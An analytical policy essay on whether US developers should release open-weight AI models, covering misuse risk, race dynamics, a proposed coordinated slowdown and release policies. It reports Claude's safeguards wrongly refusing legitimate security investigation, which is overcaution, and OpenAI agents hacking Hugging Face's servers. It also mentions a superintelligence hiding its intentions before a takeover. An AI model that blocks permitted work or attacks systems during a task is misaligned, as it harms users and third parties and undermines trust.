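The companies that signed the July letter on Microsoft's website argue that openness makes people safer. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to find weaknesses and respond to threats. Open weights let many teams look for problems at once. The signatories admit that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but point out that closed models can fail too, in ways outsiders can't detect.

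Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. He is particularly worried about biology, where an attacker with a sufficiently capable model might act quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme, which was exceptionally fast but still took a long time to protect most people.

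Both could be right about different fields. A software company can use a model to find flaws in its own code and send a fix to millions of computers within days, but nobody can develop a vaccine and immunize millions of people that quickly. The letter's signatories write mostly about cybersecurity, and their argument is much less convincing in biology.

Even in cybersecurity, the result depends on whether defenders use the models. In the invented example above, the number of attempts rises to 1,100, and defenders must cut the success rate to about 9% to keep total harm at its old level. A large bank might manage this easily, but a small hospital with old computers and no security staff might not. The hospital could still benefit if its software suppliers fix their products.

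Defenders can also prepare with closed models while those are still ahead of open-weight ones, though Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes UK AISI's warning that this window is short. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models and has given selected organisations access to its Mythos Preview model for defensive work. The window helps only defenders who can get access to closed models and use them without having their requests refused.

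In July 2026, after OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face's servers, its investigators needed to analyze the attackers' methods. The safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable wrongly classified this work as an attempted attack and blocked it, CBS News reports. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, reportedly including GLM-5.2.

This is a good example of the benefit the signatories describe. An investigator has to handle the same code as an attacker, and a filter that checks only the request can't easily tell them apart. The attack came from a closed developer's agents, so keeping weights private had not prevented it. Anthropic could have solved the investigators' problem without an open model by giving verified security teams a less restricted version of its own, although arranging this during an attack might have taken too long.

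The case supports having a capable open model available, but it gives little reason to publish a better one. GLM-5.2 was already downloadable, and K3's weights did not appear until later that month. Releasing a model more capable than existing open ones would help defenders who can't get suitable access to closed models, but it would also help every attacker. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on how many defenders lack such access. Giving more of them access to closed models would reduce that number.

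### Waiting for the first harm

Some people accept that open weights will eventually become dangerous but still oppose acting now. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes himself as neutral about open weights. He likes that people can own them outright, but he doubts open releases can continue in the long term. He would rather wait for a limited harm to change people's minds than use political influence to push for a ban he expects to fail.

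He argues that governments dislike paying to prevent a disaster but react strongly once one has begun. Safety advocates should therefore demand early action only when acting at the first sign of trouble would be too late. He thinks this applies to a superintelligent AI that tries to take over, because it would hide its intentions until it was ready. He argues that it doesn't apply to criminals with open-weight models, because they would cause visible but limited damage first and the government would then step in.

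He extends this argument to biological attacks. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. Before AI makes such attacks 1,000 times as effective, it will make them twice as effective. An attack that would have killed one person might then kill two, and he expects even that would lead the government to ban open weights.

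Alexander himself raises the main objection, that biological attacks are so rare and AI is improving so quickly that nobody may attempt one between the two points. He replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone would get the public's attention.

Going from twice to 1,000 times as effective requires about nine doublings. That would take three years if effectiveness doubled every four months, or a little over a year if it doubled every six weeks. If attempts that people recognise as AI-assisted occur at random, an average of λ times a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT).

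| Recognised attempts per year (λ) | Chance of no warning in 1 year | Chance of no warning in 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 82% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 22% |
| 2 | 14% | 0.2% |

Nobody knows how often people will attempt misuse or how fast AI will progress. Alexander's plan is fairly safe only if attempts are frequent or progress is slow, and he expects progress to be fast. The attempts also have to be recognisable, which is harder with open weights because no company keeps a record of what the attacker asked.

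Waiting is riskier still because a ban can't recall models that have already been published. Suppose an attacker needs a year to turn a newly published model into an attack. By then, developers will have published another year's worth of better models. If the dangerous interval lasts three years, only attempts that begin in the first two give a warning in time. At 0.5 attempts a year, the chance of no useful warning rises from 22% to 37%. An American ban also wouldn't stop a foreign developer from publishing the next model.

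*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion from Alexander. It argues that the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, and that people may discover a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after somebody has misused it. It favours releasing weights only when credible evidence shows that the developer can manage the risks. This would avoid relying on misuse to reveal the danger, but it could hold back useful models for years because of harms that never happen.

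Alexander's view is stronger for hacking, where attempts are common and each usually does limited damage. But his plan relies on governments reacting strongly after the first serious incidents, and they may not. By 20 November, three weeks after CrowdStrike reported the attacks that used DeepSeek, the US government had not imposed a general ban on Chinese open-weight models. Three weeks is a short time, though, and spying on foreign ministries may alarm voters less than an attack that closes hospitals.

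Alexander's argument is also about whether to campaign for a ban, which takes political influence. An American company doesn't need political influence to withhold a model that would raise the open frontier in hacking or biology, and an agency doesn't need it to decide not to pay for one. Someone could therefore agree with Alexander that a ban isn't worth fighting for now and still think American developers should avoid releasing such models.

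## Whether open releases speed up frontier development

If an American open-weight model beats every other open model, its release raises the open frontier but not the closed one, because OpenAI and Anthropic already have better models. The release can affect their next models only through how they and their rivals react, and some of those reactions would slow the two companies down.

People worry about faster AI development for different reasons. Criminals benefit when the best open models improve. Losing control of an AI system is mainly a concern with the best closed models, since the most capable systems will probably be closed at first. A release could therefore make misuse worse without bringing those systems any closer, or it could push closed developers to hurry without giving criminals anything new.

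### How a release could reach the closed frontier

Price competition from free models could either slow or speed up closed developers' work. In *Flooding the AI Frontier*, bturtel argues that free models weaken closed developers' pricing power and make huge research budgets harder to justify. If so, open releases slow the closed frontier. But customers pay extra only for what they can't get free, so a closed developer may release its next model sooner. A developer that is short of money should be more likely to slow down, while one with rich backers should be more likely to speed up. bturtel, whose startup trains on top of open models, concedes that the largest technology companies can fund research on thin or even negative margins.

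Both effects are probably small for an American release that matches Kimi K3. Kimi K3 already limits what closed developers can charge, so an American equivalent would add pressure mainly from customers who refuse to use a Chinese model.

Sharing techniques probably speeds up frontier development a little. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that one developer's decision to be more open would plausibly speed up progress, but only modestly, because so much research is already public. A rule that pushed every developer towards openness could speed up or slow down progress, since it might also reduce the rewards for invention. He defines openness as the prompt publication of source code, algorithms and research insights. Published weights reveal much less, so his argument only partly applies to them.

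Bostrom expects the gain from openness to be clearest for theory and general methods, and less clear for products that compete directly with commercial ones. An open-weight model is one of these products, though its architecture may contain a general method. Bostrom cites an economic model in which, under some assumptions, donated innovations displace so much commercial research that growth falls.

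Training open models tends to slow frontier development, at least at first, because it uses chips that could otherwise train closed models. If Google moved chips from Gemini to Gemma, Gemini would progress more slowly. A new laboratory that rented 10,000 chips would have a smaller effect, by making chips slightly scarcer for everyone else. Over several years the effect could reverse, because demand from people running open models gives chip makers a reason to expand production.

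Rivals' responses are the hardest part to predict. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. It objects that this argument treats the rival's choice as fixed, when racing makes the rival more likely to race too.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental evidence that competition can lead to unsafe development. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the game would last. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but it also increased the risk to the player who chose it, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. Unsafe choices came from early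 momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, as well as the players' appetite for risk.

Players in a game are an imperfect guide to how Moonshot or OpenAI would behave, since companies also answer to investors and governments. But if fear of falling behind does drive unsafe choices, a US open model that surpasses China's best open model should provoke Chinese developers more than one that only matches it, because it would put them behind in open models.

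### The race model

A release could also shorten the leader's lead, leaving it less time for safety work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

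Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is small, cutting corners matters more than skill.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the best team leads the next one by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up has to reduce its own safety to *s* − Δ to draw level. Winning that way is worth *s* − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up has no reason to compete as long as

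*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, or equivalently *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as Δ/*e*, capped at 1, without losing its lead. If *e* = 1, the leader can be 50% safe with a lead of 0.5, but only 10% safe with a lead of 0.1.

What teams know also matters. Setting μ = 1 in the formulas that Armstrong and his co-authors derive gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
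|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the danger is lowest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is behind has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close can't take many precautions without risking its lead. Adding teams increases the danger here, unless skill matters enough and teams know only their own capabilities. In that case, more teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

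Bostrom applies this reasoning to openness. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them get close to the frontier. A developer might need six months to install and test a control system after the rest of its AI is finished. With a one-year lead it can do this work, but in a close race it might lose the lead to a less careful developer. The same applies to any safety measure that makes an AI slower or less capable. In a large enough group of competitors, at least one will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards.

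He thinks this loss of time matters more than any effect of openness on the speed of research. He also thinks openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise powerful AI, and that it lets outsiders help with safety. Outside help may be worth more for safety than for capability, because developers can more easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about whether it works.

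### How well the model fits two countries with many firms

In the model, the leader's safety depends on Δ, its distance from the runner-up, and the runner-up to a leading American company is usually another American company. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch them. If the two companies' best models score 167 and 166 on Epoch's index, an open-weight model that scores 166 gives the runner-up no new capability, so Δ doesn't change. The release matters more for companies further back, which could use it to join the leading group.

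A single value of *e* for all rivals is also unrealistic. In *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), Amodei mainly fears authoritarian governments, so he would presumably rather lose to OpenAI than to the Chinese army. Enmity is probably higher between the two countries than within them, so the same small lead leaves an American leader less room for precautions when the pursuer is Chinese than when it is American.

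The model's least realistic assumption is that teams' capabilities are independent. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes how Chinese developers benefit from American progress. They train on American models' outputs and save computing by using methods that American companies have already proved. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without these advantages. When a follower's progress depends on the leader's, the leader can slow down and lose less of its lead than the model implies.

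Real developers also release one model after another, rather than racing to a single finish, and can learn from accidents. *To regulate or not* (2019) comes closer to this by modeling a race of many rounds, in which safe developers use extra resources and move more slowly than unsafe ones. Its results depend on how near the goal is. But only the unsafe developer bears the risk in that model, whereas the disaster in *Racing to the Precipice* affects every team.

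Publishing weights tells rivals exactly what a released model can do, which could make a race more dangerous. This finding is the hardest to turn into advice, because the race model leaves out public debate and outside safety research and so can't show that secrecy is better overall. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that racing promotes secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. A release that only matches K3 would tell rivals little and add little to safety research, since rivals can already measure K3 and safety researchers can already study it.

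### A worked example

In an illustrative case, the closed frontier is at 167 points, the best Chinese open-weight model is at 162 and the best American one is at 154, with the closed and open frontiers both rising by 15 points a year. Before any American release, the closed frontier leads the open one by 5 points, or four months.

A matching release raises U by 8 points, to 162, and doesn't change the open frontier. An exceeding release at 166 raises the open frontier by 4 points. Chinese developers would have reached 166 in a little over three months anyway, so the release makes that capability public about three months early. If nobody reacts and the American developer publishes nothing more, the open frontier then returns to its old path.

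| Case | Open frontier at release | Open frontier a year later | Closed frontier a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No American release | 162 | 177 | 182 |
| Matching, nobody reacts | 162 | 177 | 182 |
| Matching, Chinese developers speed up to 18 points a year | 162 | 180 | 182 |
| Matching, closed developers speed up to 18 as well | 162 | 180 | 185 |
| Exceeding by 4, nobody reacts | 166 | 177 | 182 |
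| Exceeding by 4, Chinese developers build on it | 166 | 181 | 182 |

A matching release can therefore speed up both frontiers if other developers react to it. In the third row, Chinese developers who have lost users to the American model work faster to win them back, and a year later the open frontier is 3 points higher than it would have been, which puts it 2.4 months ahead. In the fourth row, closed developers work faster to keep their 5-point lead. If the American open-weight developer then matches the new Chinese model, the cycle can repeat, even though none of the American releases exceeds the open frontier when it comes out.

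Chinese developers can react like this only if they have spare chips or a finished model they haven't released. Chips are scarce, so they would find it hard to train faster, but they could publish a finished model earlier than planned. That would raise the open frontier without improving the best model in China. A matching release might also slow Chinese developers down by taking customers whose payments would have funded their next model. If their growth fell to 12 points a year, the open frontier would reach only 174.

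Closed developers may also be unable to speed up much, because they already race one another. thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy of staying at the frontier to set a good example itself induces others to race. An American open-weight model less capable than the best closed models adds one more competitor to a race that was already fast, so the closed developers' reaction in the fourth row seems less likely than the Chinese reaction in the third.

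### What happened after R1 and K3

DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026 are the best available tests of whether strong open models change what closed developers do. Nobody seems to have published a careful study of closed developers' prices or release dates after either release, and the partial evidence is hard to interpret.

Prices for a given level of AI capability were already falling fast before R1. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said R1 fit an existing trend in which costs fell about fourfold a year. If that is right, a closed developer that cut its price by 75% in the year after R1 would only have matched the trend. Amodei had a commercial reason to play down the release, but any estimate of its effect on prices still has to account for the existing decline.

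There is better evidence that open models put competitive pressure on frontier developers than that those developers have responded. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that four of the six most used models on OpenRouter in April 2026 were Chinese, and attributes their rise partly to cost. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* describes many users moving from expensive frontier models to cheaper ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. bturtel thinks American prices would probably be higher without Chinese models, but gives no price data. However, closed providers still received nearly all of OpenRouter's model revenue in mid-2025, so R1 had not yet taken much of their revenue there.

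The clearest effect of open releases on timing involves American open models. bturtel reports that OpenAI admitted Chinese open-weight models had motivated it to release gpt-oss. This shows that open releases can prompt other open releases, as the worked example requires. But gpt-oss scored below an already available Qwen model, so it did not raise the open frontier on Epoch's index. OpenAI launched GPT-5 the same week, about seven months after R1. Nobody outside the company can tell whether GPT-5 would have come later without R1.

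Epoch's overall trend shows no obvious effect either. Epoch estimates growth of about 15 points a year since 2024, so the fast growth started before R1. A steady trend can't rule out an effect, because progress might have slowed without R1, but it gives no reason to assume one.

K3's effect is even harder to assess because other major events happened at about the same time. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the month that Moonshot announced the model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. If closed models improved unusually quickly after July, that help could be the reason rather than K3, and the Hugging Face attack could have caused any delays.

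Researchers could better identify the cause by comparing tasks. If K3 put pressure on closed developers, they probably cut prices or rushed out upgrades more for work that K3 does well, such as building websites, than for work where it lags, such as very hard academic questions. Similar changes for both kinds of work would suggest a different cause.

### Open weights and a coordinated slowdown

In his September essay, Amodei proposed improving AI models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers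 used the time well.

Willison reports that 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter on 28 July, the day after K3's weights appeared. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

Public weights complicate such a plan. A company's agreement to limit its own training doesn't bind people who download its model, and no evaluator monitors them as they train it further. If Chinese developers also keep moving at full speed, the slowdown can't gain more time than the length of the American lead. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Amodei himself acknowledges this limit.

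In the worked example, the outcome depends heavily on how Chinese developers respond. Suppose the critical level is 197 points. At 15 points a year, the closed frontier would reach it in two years. Halving that rate to 7.5 points a year would delay American companies by two more years, but Chinese developers might reach that level first.

| Chinese progress during the slowdown | Americans reach 197 | Chinese reach 197 | Time gained before anyone does |
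|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year | 4 years | 2.3 years | 4 months |
| 10 points a year | 4 years | 3.5 years | 18 months |
| 7.5 points a year | 4 years | 4.7 years | 24 months |

People who think a slowdown is workable reply that open models trail closed ones because they depend on them. In *America First*, mtslive suggests that if Chinese progress follows American progress, slowing American models might slow the whole world without a treaty. mtslive calls this speculation and wants someone to measure how much of each foreign release comes from the public capabilities of American models.

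ChinaTalk also argues that restricting American companies' computing would use up some of the lead but probably not all of it. Holding finished models back for safety tests might use up even less. If following American models saves Chinese developers about six months, and American companies hold each new model back for six months longer, Chinese developers also go six months without new models to learn from. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China, which gives it a lead of one to two years. This is similar to ChinaTalk's estimate of how far behind China would be if it could not follow.

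This reply is fairly persuasive about who leads, and it makes the first row of the table look too pessimistic. It is less persuasive about misuse, because trailing open models still eventually reach any given level of danger, and they do so without the safeguards that a closed service can apply. A slowdown would give defenders more time before then, but only if progress on the best open models also slowed.

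The reply also gives a reason to avoid exceeding releases during a slowdown. If an American company published a model at 166 and Chinese developers built on it, they would reach 197 about three months sooner at 15 points a year. At 10 points a year, they would reach it about five months sooner, cutting the time gained from 18 months to 13. Holding closed models back also achieves less if somebody publishes the weights of a nearly equivalent model. A matching release would give Chinese developers no head start, so it would be compatible with a slowdown unless it provoked them to speed up.

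American open-weight developers would still need rules. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes Amodei as wanting regulation that covers all American frontier companies, including unwilling ones, but notes that he doesn't mention open-source models. The article's concern is that such rules would protect Anthropic from smaller competitors. Exempting small companies would address that, but it would also let a startup with little revenue publish a model more capable than any existing open one. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi argues that no law can both let anyone publish any open model and deal with catastrophic risks.

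Regulators would also need to know where the frontier is. On ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert of the ATOM Project argues that nobody can measure it. That is a serious objection to a limit on the growth of closed models, because the best ones may be unreleased. A rule for open releases is easier to enforce because anyone can test, though imprecisely, the downloadable models a new release would be compared with.

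Neither government has accepted the proposed slowdown. Trump rejected it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports. In his essay, Amodei also asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and Beijing called the plan a Cold War script, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The state newspaper China Daily described the plan as an attempt "to blunt China's AI advance", but also called for the two countries to cooperate on risks that neither can manage alone. Beijing's draft export controls could still slow the advance of open models by preventing the publication of some of the largest Chinese ones. The controls would not slow the training of those models, so they would do more to limit misuse than to gain time for safety work.

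## Ways to compete on open weights without advancing capabilities

A release policy must specify what a developer publishes, when, after which test, and who decides. The seven policies in the table cover most proposals, from publishing nothing to publishing a model better than any already available to download. Where no proposal specifies a detail, the table gives a plausible one.

| Policy | What the developer publishes | When | Test before release | Who decides |
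|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | nothing new | never | none | developer, or Congress through a ban |
| Delayed release | weights of its closed flagships | a fixed time after launch, such as 12 months | dangerous capabilities | developer, under a public commitment |
| Matching release | a model no better than the best download in any dangerous field | once that download exists | side-by-side comparison with it | outside evaluator |
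| Small or specialised models | models below a size limit, or for one harmless field | any time | dangerous capabilities after fine-tuning | developer |
| Fully open research models | weights, data and code | as the grant requires | the same, plus a check of the data and recipe | developer and funder |
| Access for vetted users | nothing publicly | at launch or after a delay | identity checks and audits of users | developer |
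| Exceeding release | a model better than any download | when it is ready | a fixed limit on danger | developer or regulator |

### Publishing nothing, or publishing late

If American developers published nothing new, they would add no misuse risk and give Chinese developers nothing, but buyers who need their own copy of the weights would keep using Chinese models. The policy would be hard to impose, because Nvidia, OpenAI and others already publish weights and would probably stop only if the US government made them. After GLM-5.2 appeared, Nathan Lambert wrote on Interconnects AI that he expected the government to ban or indefinitely delay open models meaningfully more capable than GLM-5.2, probably within six months. He thought such a ban would be a big mistake. Kimi K3 passed that level in July, but no ban had followed by late November.

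Under a delay rule, a company would publish the weights of each closed flagship a fixed time after launching it. By then it would have earned much of the premium that buyers pay for a new model, and users would know when to expect the next weights. How the published model compares with Chinese ones depends on the open lag. If the closed frontier rises by 1.25 points a month on Epoch's index, the lag is *L* months and the delay is *D* months, the published model is

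1.25 × (*L* − *D*)

points above the best Chinese download. With a six-month lag, a 12-month delay produces a model 7.5 points below that download, and a three-month delay produces one almost 4 points above it. But if Chinese developers stopped publishing, the lag would grow by a month every month. After six months the same 12-month rule would start to produce exceeding releases, although nobody had changed it.

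Progress is also uneven across fields. GPT-5.5's hacking ability jumped in April, and GLM-5.2 had still not caught up in July, when a three-month delay would have made that ability public. So a delay rule must also require that someone has already published a model as good in each dangerous field.

### Small models and research models

OpenAI and Google already publish models much smaller than their flagships, and gpt-oss has shown that such models can attract users. *Position* (2025), a paper on small "analog" models, proposes requiring each leading laboratory to publish a small counterpart of its large models, so that outsiders could study safety and look for ways to understand how the models work internally. The paper claims that methods developed on small models carry over well to the largest ones, and that producing these models would cost the laboratories little because they could reuse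 their data and infrastructure.

If methods developed on a small model also work on its larger counterpart, researchers can get much of what they want without the weights of a leading model. But some dangerous behaviour may appear only in larger models, and researchers couldn't find it by studying a small one. A small model that closely resembles the leading model could also show Chinese developers more about its design than an unrelated small model would.

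Limiting a model's size is not enough to make it safe, because developers keep fitting more ability into models that run on one computer. Whether a specialised model is safe to publish also depends on its speciality. A model that only translates contracts is safe to publish at almost any level of skill, but a small model trained to design proteins might be more dangerous than a large general one.

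Fully open research models give academics the training data they need, and a funder can make the release a condition of its grant. But they also reveal more than open weights alone. A Chinese developer with a better model could still learn from a good way of cleaning data, so the evaluator has to consider the training method as well as the model's scores. And if the original developer filtered hazardous biology out of the training data, anyone with the code and enough chips can add it back and retrain the model.

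### Matching releases

To apply a matching rule, an evaluator has to compare a model with its rival separately in hacking, biology and any other field where misuse could be serious, because two models with the same overall score can differ in any one of them. For example, if an index averages ten fields equally, a model that scores 10 points higher than its rival in hacking and about 1.1 points lower in each of the other nine fields has the same average.

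Those comparisons are noisy, so it matters a lot what the tests must show before a release. One version of the rule allows a release unless tests show that the American model is better. A stricter version allows it only if tests rule out an American advantage of 5 percentage points or more. The figures below assume that the Chinese model solves 30% of hacking tasks, that results are independent, and that the evaluator accepts a 5% chance of error.

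| Tasks given to each model | Chance that a model 8 points better passes the lenient rule | Chance that an equal model passes the strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67% | 19% |
| 1,000 | under 2% | 79% |

With 100 tasks, the lenient rule usually lets through a model that is clearly better at hacking, and the strict rule usually blocks one that is no better. UK AISI's July study used 70 narrow tasks, and the Chrome test used 41 flaws. Giving both models the same tasks and repeating each attempt would reduce the noise, but evaluators would probably still need much larger test sets to make a strict rule fair to developers.

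Developers also have reasons to declare parity early. The first American company to publish an equivalent of K3 would get most of the attention, and a company that runs its own comparison can choose the tests and a flattering baseline. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro six months closer to the closed frontier than CAISI's did, so an American developer that trusted them would set the baseline about 7.5 points too high. Announced but unreleased models are an even worse baseline, because an American release timed to match Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5 might have exceeded everything available.

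A workable rule would count only weights that people can already download. An evaluator independent of the developer would choose the tests before seeing any results and keep some tests private. No such rule exists, but CAISI did most of this when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Buyers still may not switch to a model that is merely as good. The Manhattan Institute says a main reason for choosing Chinese models is unrelated to capability: American open releases are one-off and voluntary, so developers can't plan around them. It also reports that 81% of Chinese open models with more than 20 billion parameters carry the permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, compared with 29% of American ones. In CAISI's 2025 tests, gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model.

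An American model could be more dependable, more permissively licensed and harder to hijack than a Chinese one without being any better at hacking or biology. These advantages might persuade a bank or a hospital to choose it. They are less likely to persuade programmers who switch models every few weeks in search of the best results, and nobody seems to have measured how many buyers belong to each group.

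### An antitrust exemption in exchange for weights

In October 2026 Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer of the Manhattan Institute proposed a way to get leading AI laboratories to release open-weight models regularly, which they otherwise have little reason to do. The laboratories want an antitrust safe harbour, which would protect them from liability when they cooperate on security threats such as theft and distillation. Under the proposal, a laboratory that claimed this protection would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The Manhattan Institute's *New Policy Memo* describes the trade as both pro-security and pro-competition.

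The Manhattan Institute says the published models must be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the companies' intellectual property. It admits that the range of models meeting all three conditions is narrow. Epoch estimates that the best closed model is about 8 points ahead of the best open one. If the laboratories kept published models four months (5 points) behind their best, those models could lead the Chinese ones by at most 3 points. A six-month lag would reduce that lead to half a point.

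If "beat" means scoring higher, every model in that zone is also an exceeding release. But according to the same memo, Chinese models win today largely on price. If that is right, an equally capable American model that many hosts offered cheaply could beat them, and Congress could require matching releases instead. A matching rule can clash with a fixed schedule, because a release date may arrive before anyone has published an equally capable model. The company could then keep to the schedule by publishing an older or smaller model that meets the rule, though this may disappoint users.

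The trade also depends on how much the laboratories want the safe harbour. Just Security reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have suggested for years that antitrust concerns hold back cooperation on security. Employees of some leading developers blame cautious company lawyers. The government made matters worse in late 2024 by withdrawing guidance from 2000.

Current and former antitrust officials are skeptical of an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. The Justice Department is reportedly considering new guidance, and companies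 can already ask it to review a planned collaboration. A laboratory that can get legal certainty this way has little reason to release weights in exchange for it.

According to Mondaq, the government's 2014 policy on sharing information about cyber threats, a likely model for new guidance, doesn't necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. A broader safe harbour that allowed this would give companies that wanted to slow down together, as Amodei has proposed, a stronger reason to accept the trade. But Congress would then be letting the main competitors limit their output, which is the kind of agreement that worries antitrust officials most.

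### Selling the right to distil

Sequoia Capital proposes that the leading laboratories keep their weights closed but sell "structured training rights", which would let qualifying Western and allied companies train their own models on a closed model's outputs. Access could lag behind the frontier and cover only certain capabilities, excluding the most sensitive biological and cyber ones. The seller would verify, meter and audit each buyer. If no voluntary market developed, Washington could make such sales a condition of major federal AI contracts.

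The investment firm also wants continued work on American base models and stronger defences against foreign distillation. It does not specify who would qualify, how long the delay should be or what access should cost. Its main complaint, that American startups may lawfully learn from Kimi but not from Claude or GPT, is reasonable.

The proposal has a major flaw as a way to avoid advancing open capabilities, because buyers could publish the models they train. A startup that distilled a six-month-old Claude model and added good ideas of its own might publish a model more capable than the best Chinese open-weight model. Nobody would audit the people who downloaded it, even though the seller would have audited the startup. A contract could close this gap by requiring any model to pass a matching test before the buyer publishes it. Withholding cyber capabilities would help less than it might seem,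 because programming skill carries over to hacking.

Price is another obstacle. A closed developer would want at least as much as it expected to lose to the buyer's cheaper model, and a startup that planned to give its weights away might not be able to pay that.

Vetted access can also mean giving approved people, such as the Hugging Face investigators, a less restricted model but not allowing them to train on it. This does little to help a company that has to run the weights itself. A valuable new programme would also attract the kind of fraudulent accounts that Chinese companies allegedly used to access Claude.

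### Safer models, tiers and exceeding releases

Simon Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. He argues that America has the researchers and an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity, so it is best placed to work out how to remove dangerous capabilities from open models and build guardrails that users can't easily strip out. It could share those methods with China, much as it shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, and spread them through its own releases. He also thinks the two governments would find it easier to agree on safety standards if both had leading open models. Their commitments would then be comparable, he argues, and Beijing would have less reason to see an American proposal as an attack on its industry.

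Sharing safety methods is the strongest part of this plan, if the methods can be made to work. Publishing safer models would help less, because criminals can keep using K3, so a safer American model mostly protects the honest people who use it. The diplomatic argument requires American open models good enough to fall under an agreement, and a model equal to K3 would be good enough.

Hedlin proposes to pay for this with an advance market commitment. The government would set objective criteria for performance and safety, promise a sum to developers whose models met them, and pay only on delivery, without taking a stake in the company. He thinks the programme needs tens of billions of dollars. He also proposes that agencies that benefit most from running their own models favour secure American open ones, and that laboratories with closed models consider selling distillation rights.

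Whether paying for open-weight models advances capabilities depends on how officials write the performance criterion. If they paid for the highest score, they would reward models more capable than any already available to download. They could instead require developers to match the best downloadable model and pay a bonus for resistance to hijacking or for safeguards that survive fine-tuning, so that developers competed on safety. Officials would have to raise the baseline as Chinese models improved, and a company that had spent two years trying to meet it might want compensation if it fell short.

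Özcan and colleagues propose replacing the choice between open and closed with tiers of openness, with each model's tier based on a rigorous risk assessment. The paper divides the work between the organisations that build and fund models, those that evaluate them and set standards, and the governments that enforce the rules. A developer might then release one model to everyone, give a riskier one only to vetted researchers, and offer a third only through its own service.

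The paper identifies a real gap, since one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. But a tiered rule is based on absolute danger, so it would block an American equivalent of K3 if K3 failed the assessment. It would also allow a harmless model that beat K3 only at mathematics, even though that model would advance open-weight capabilities. A careful policy could apply both a tiered rule and a matching rule to hacking and biology, and drop the matching rule in fields where nobody expects serious misuse.

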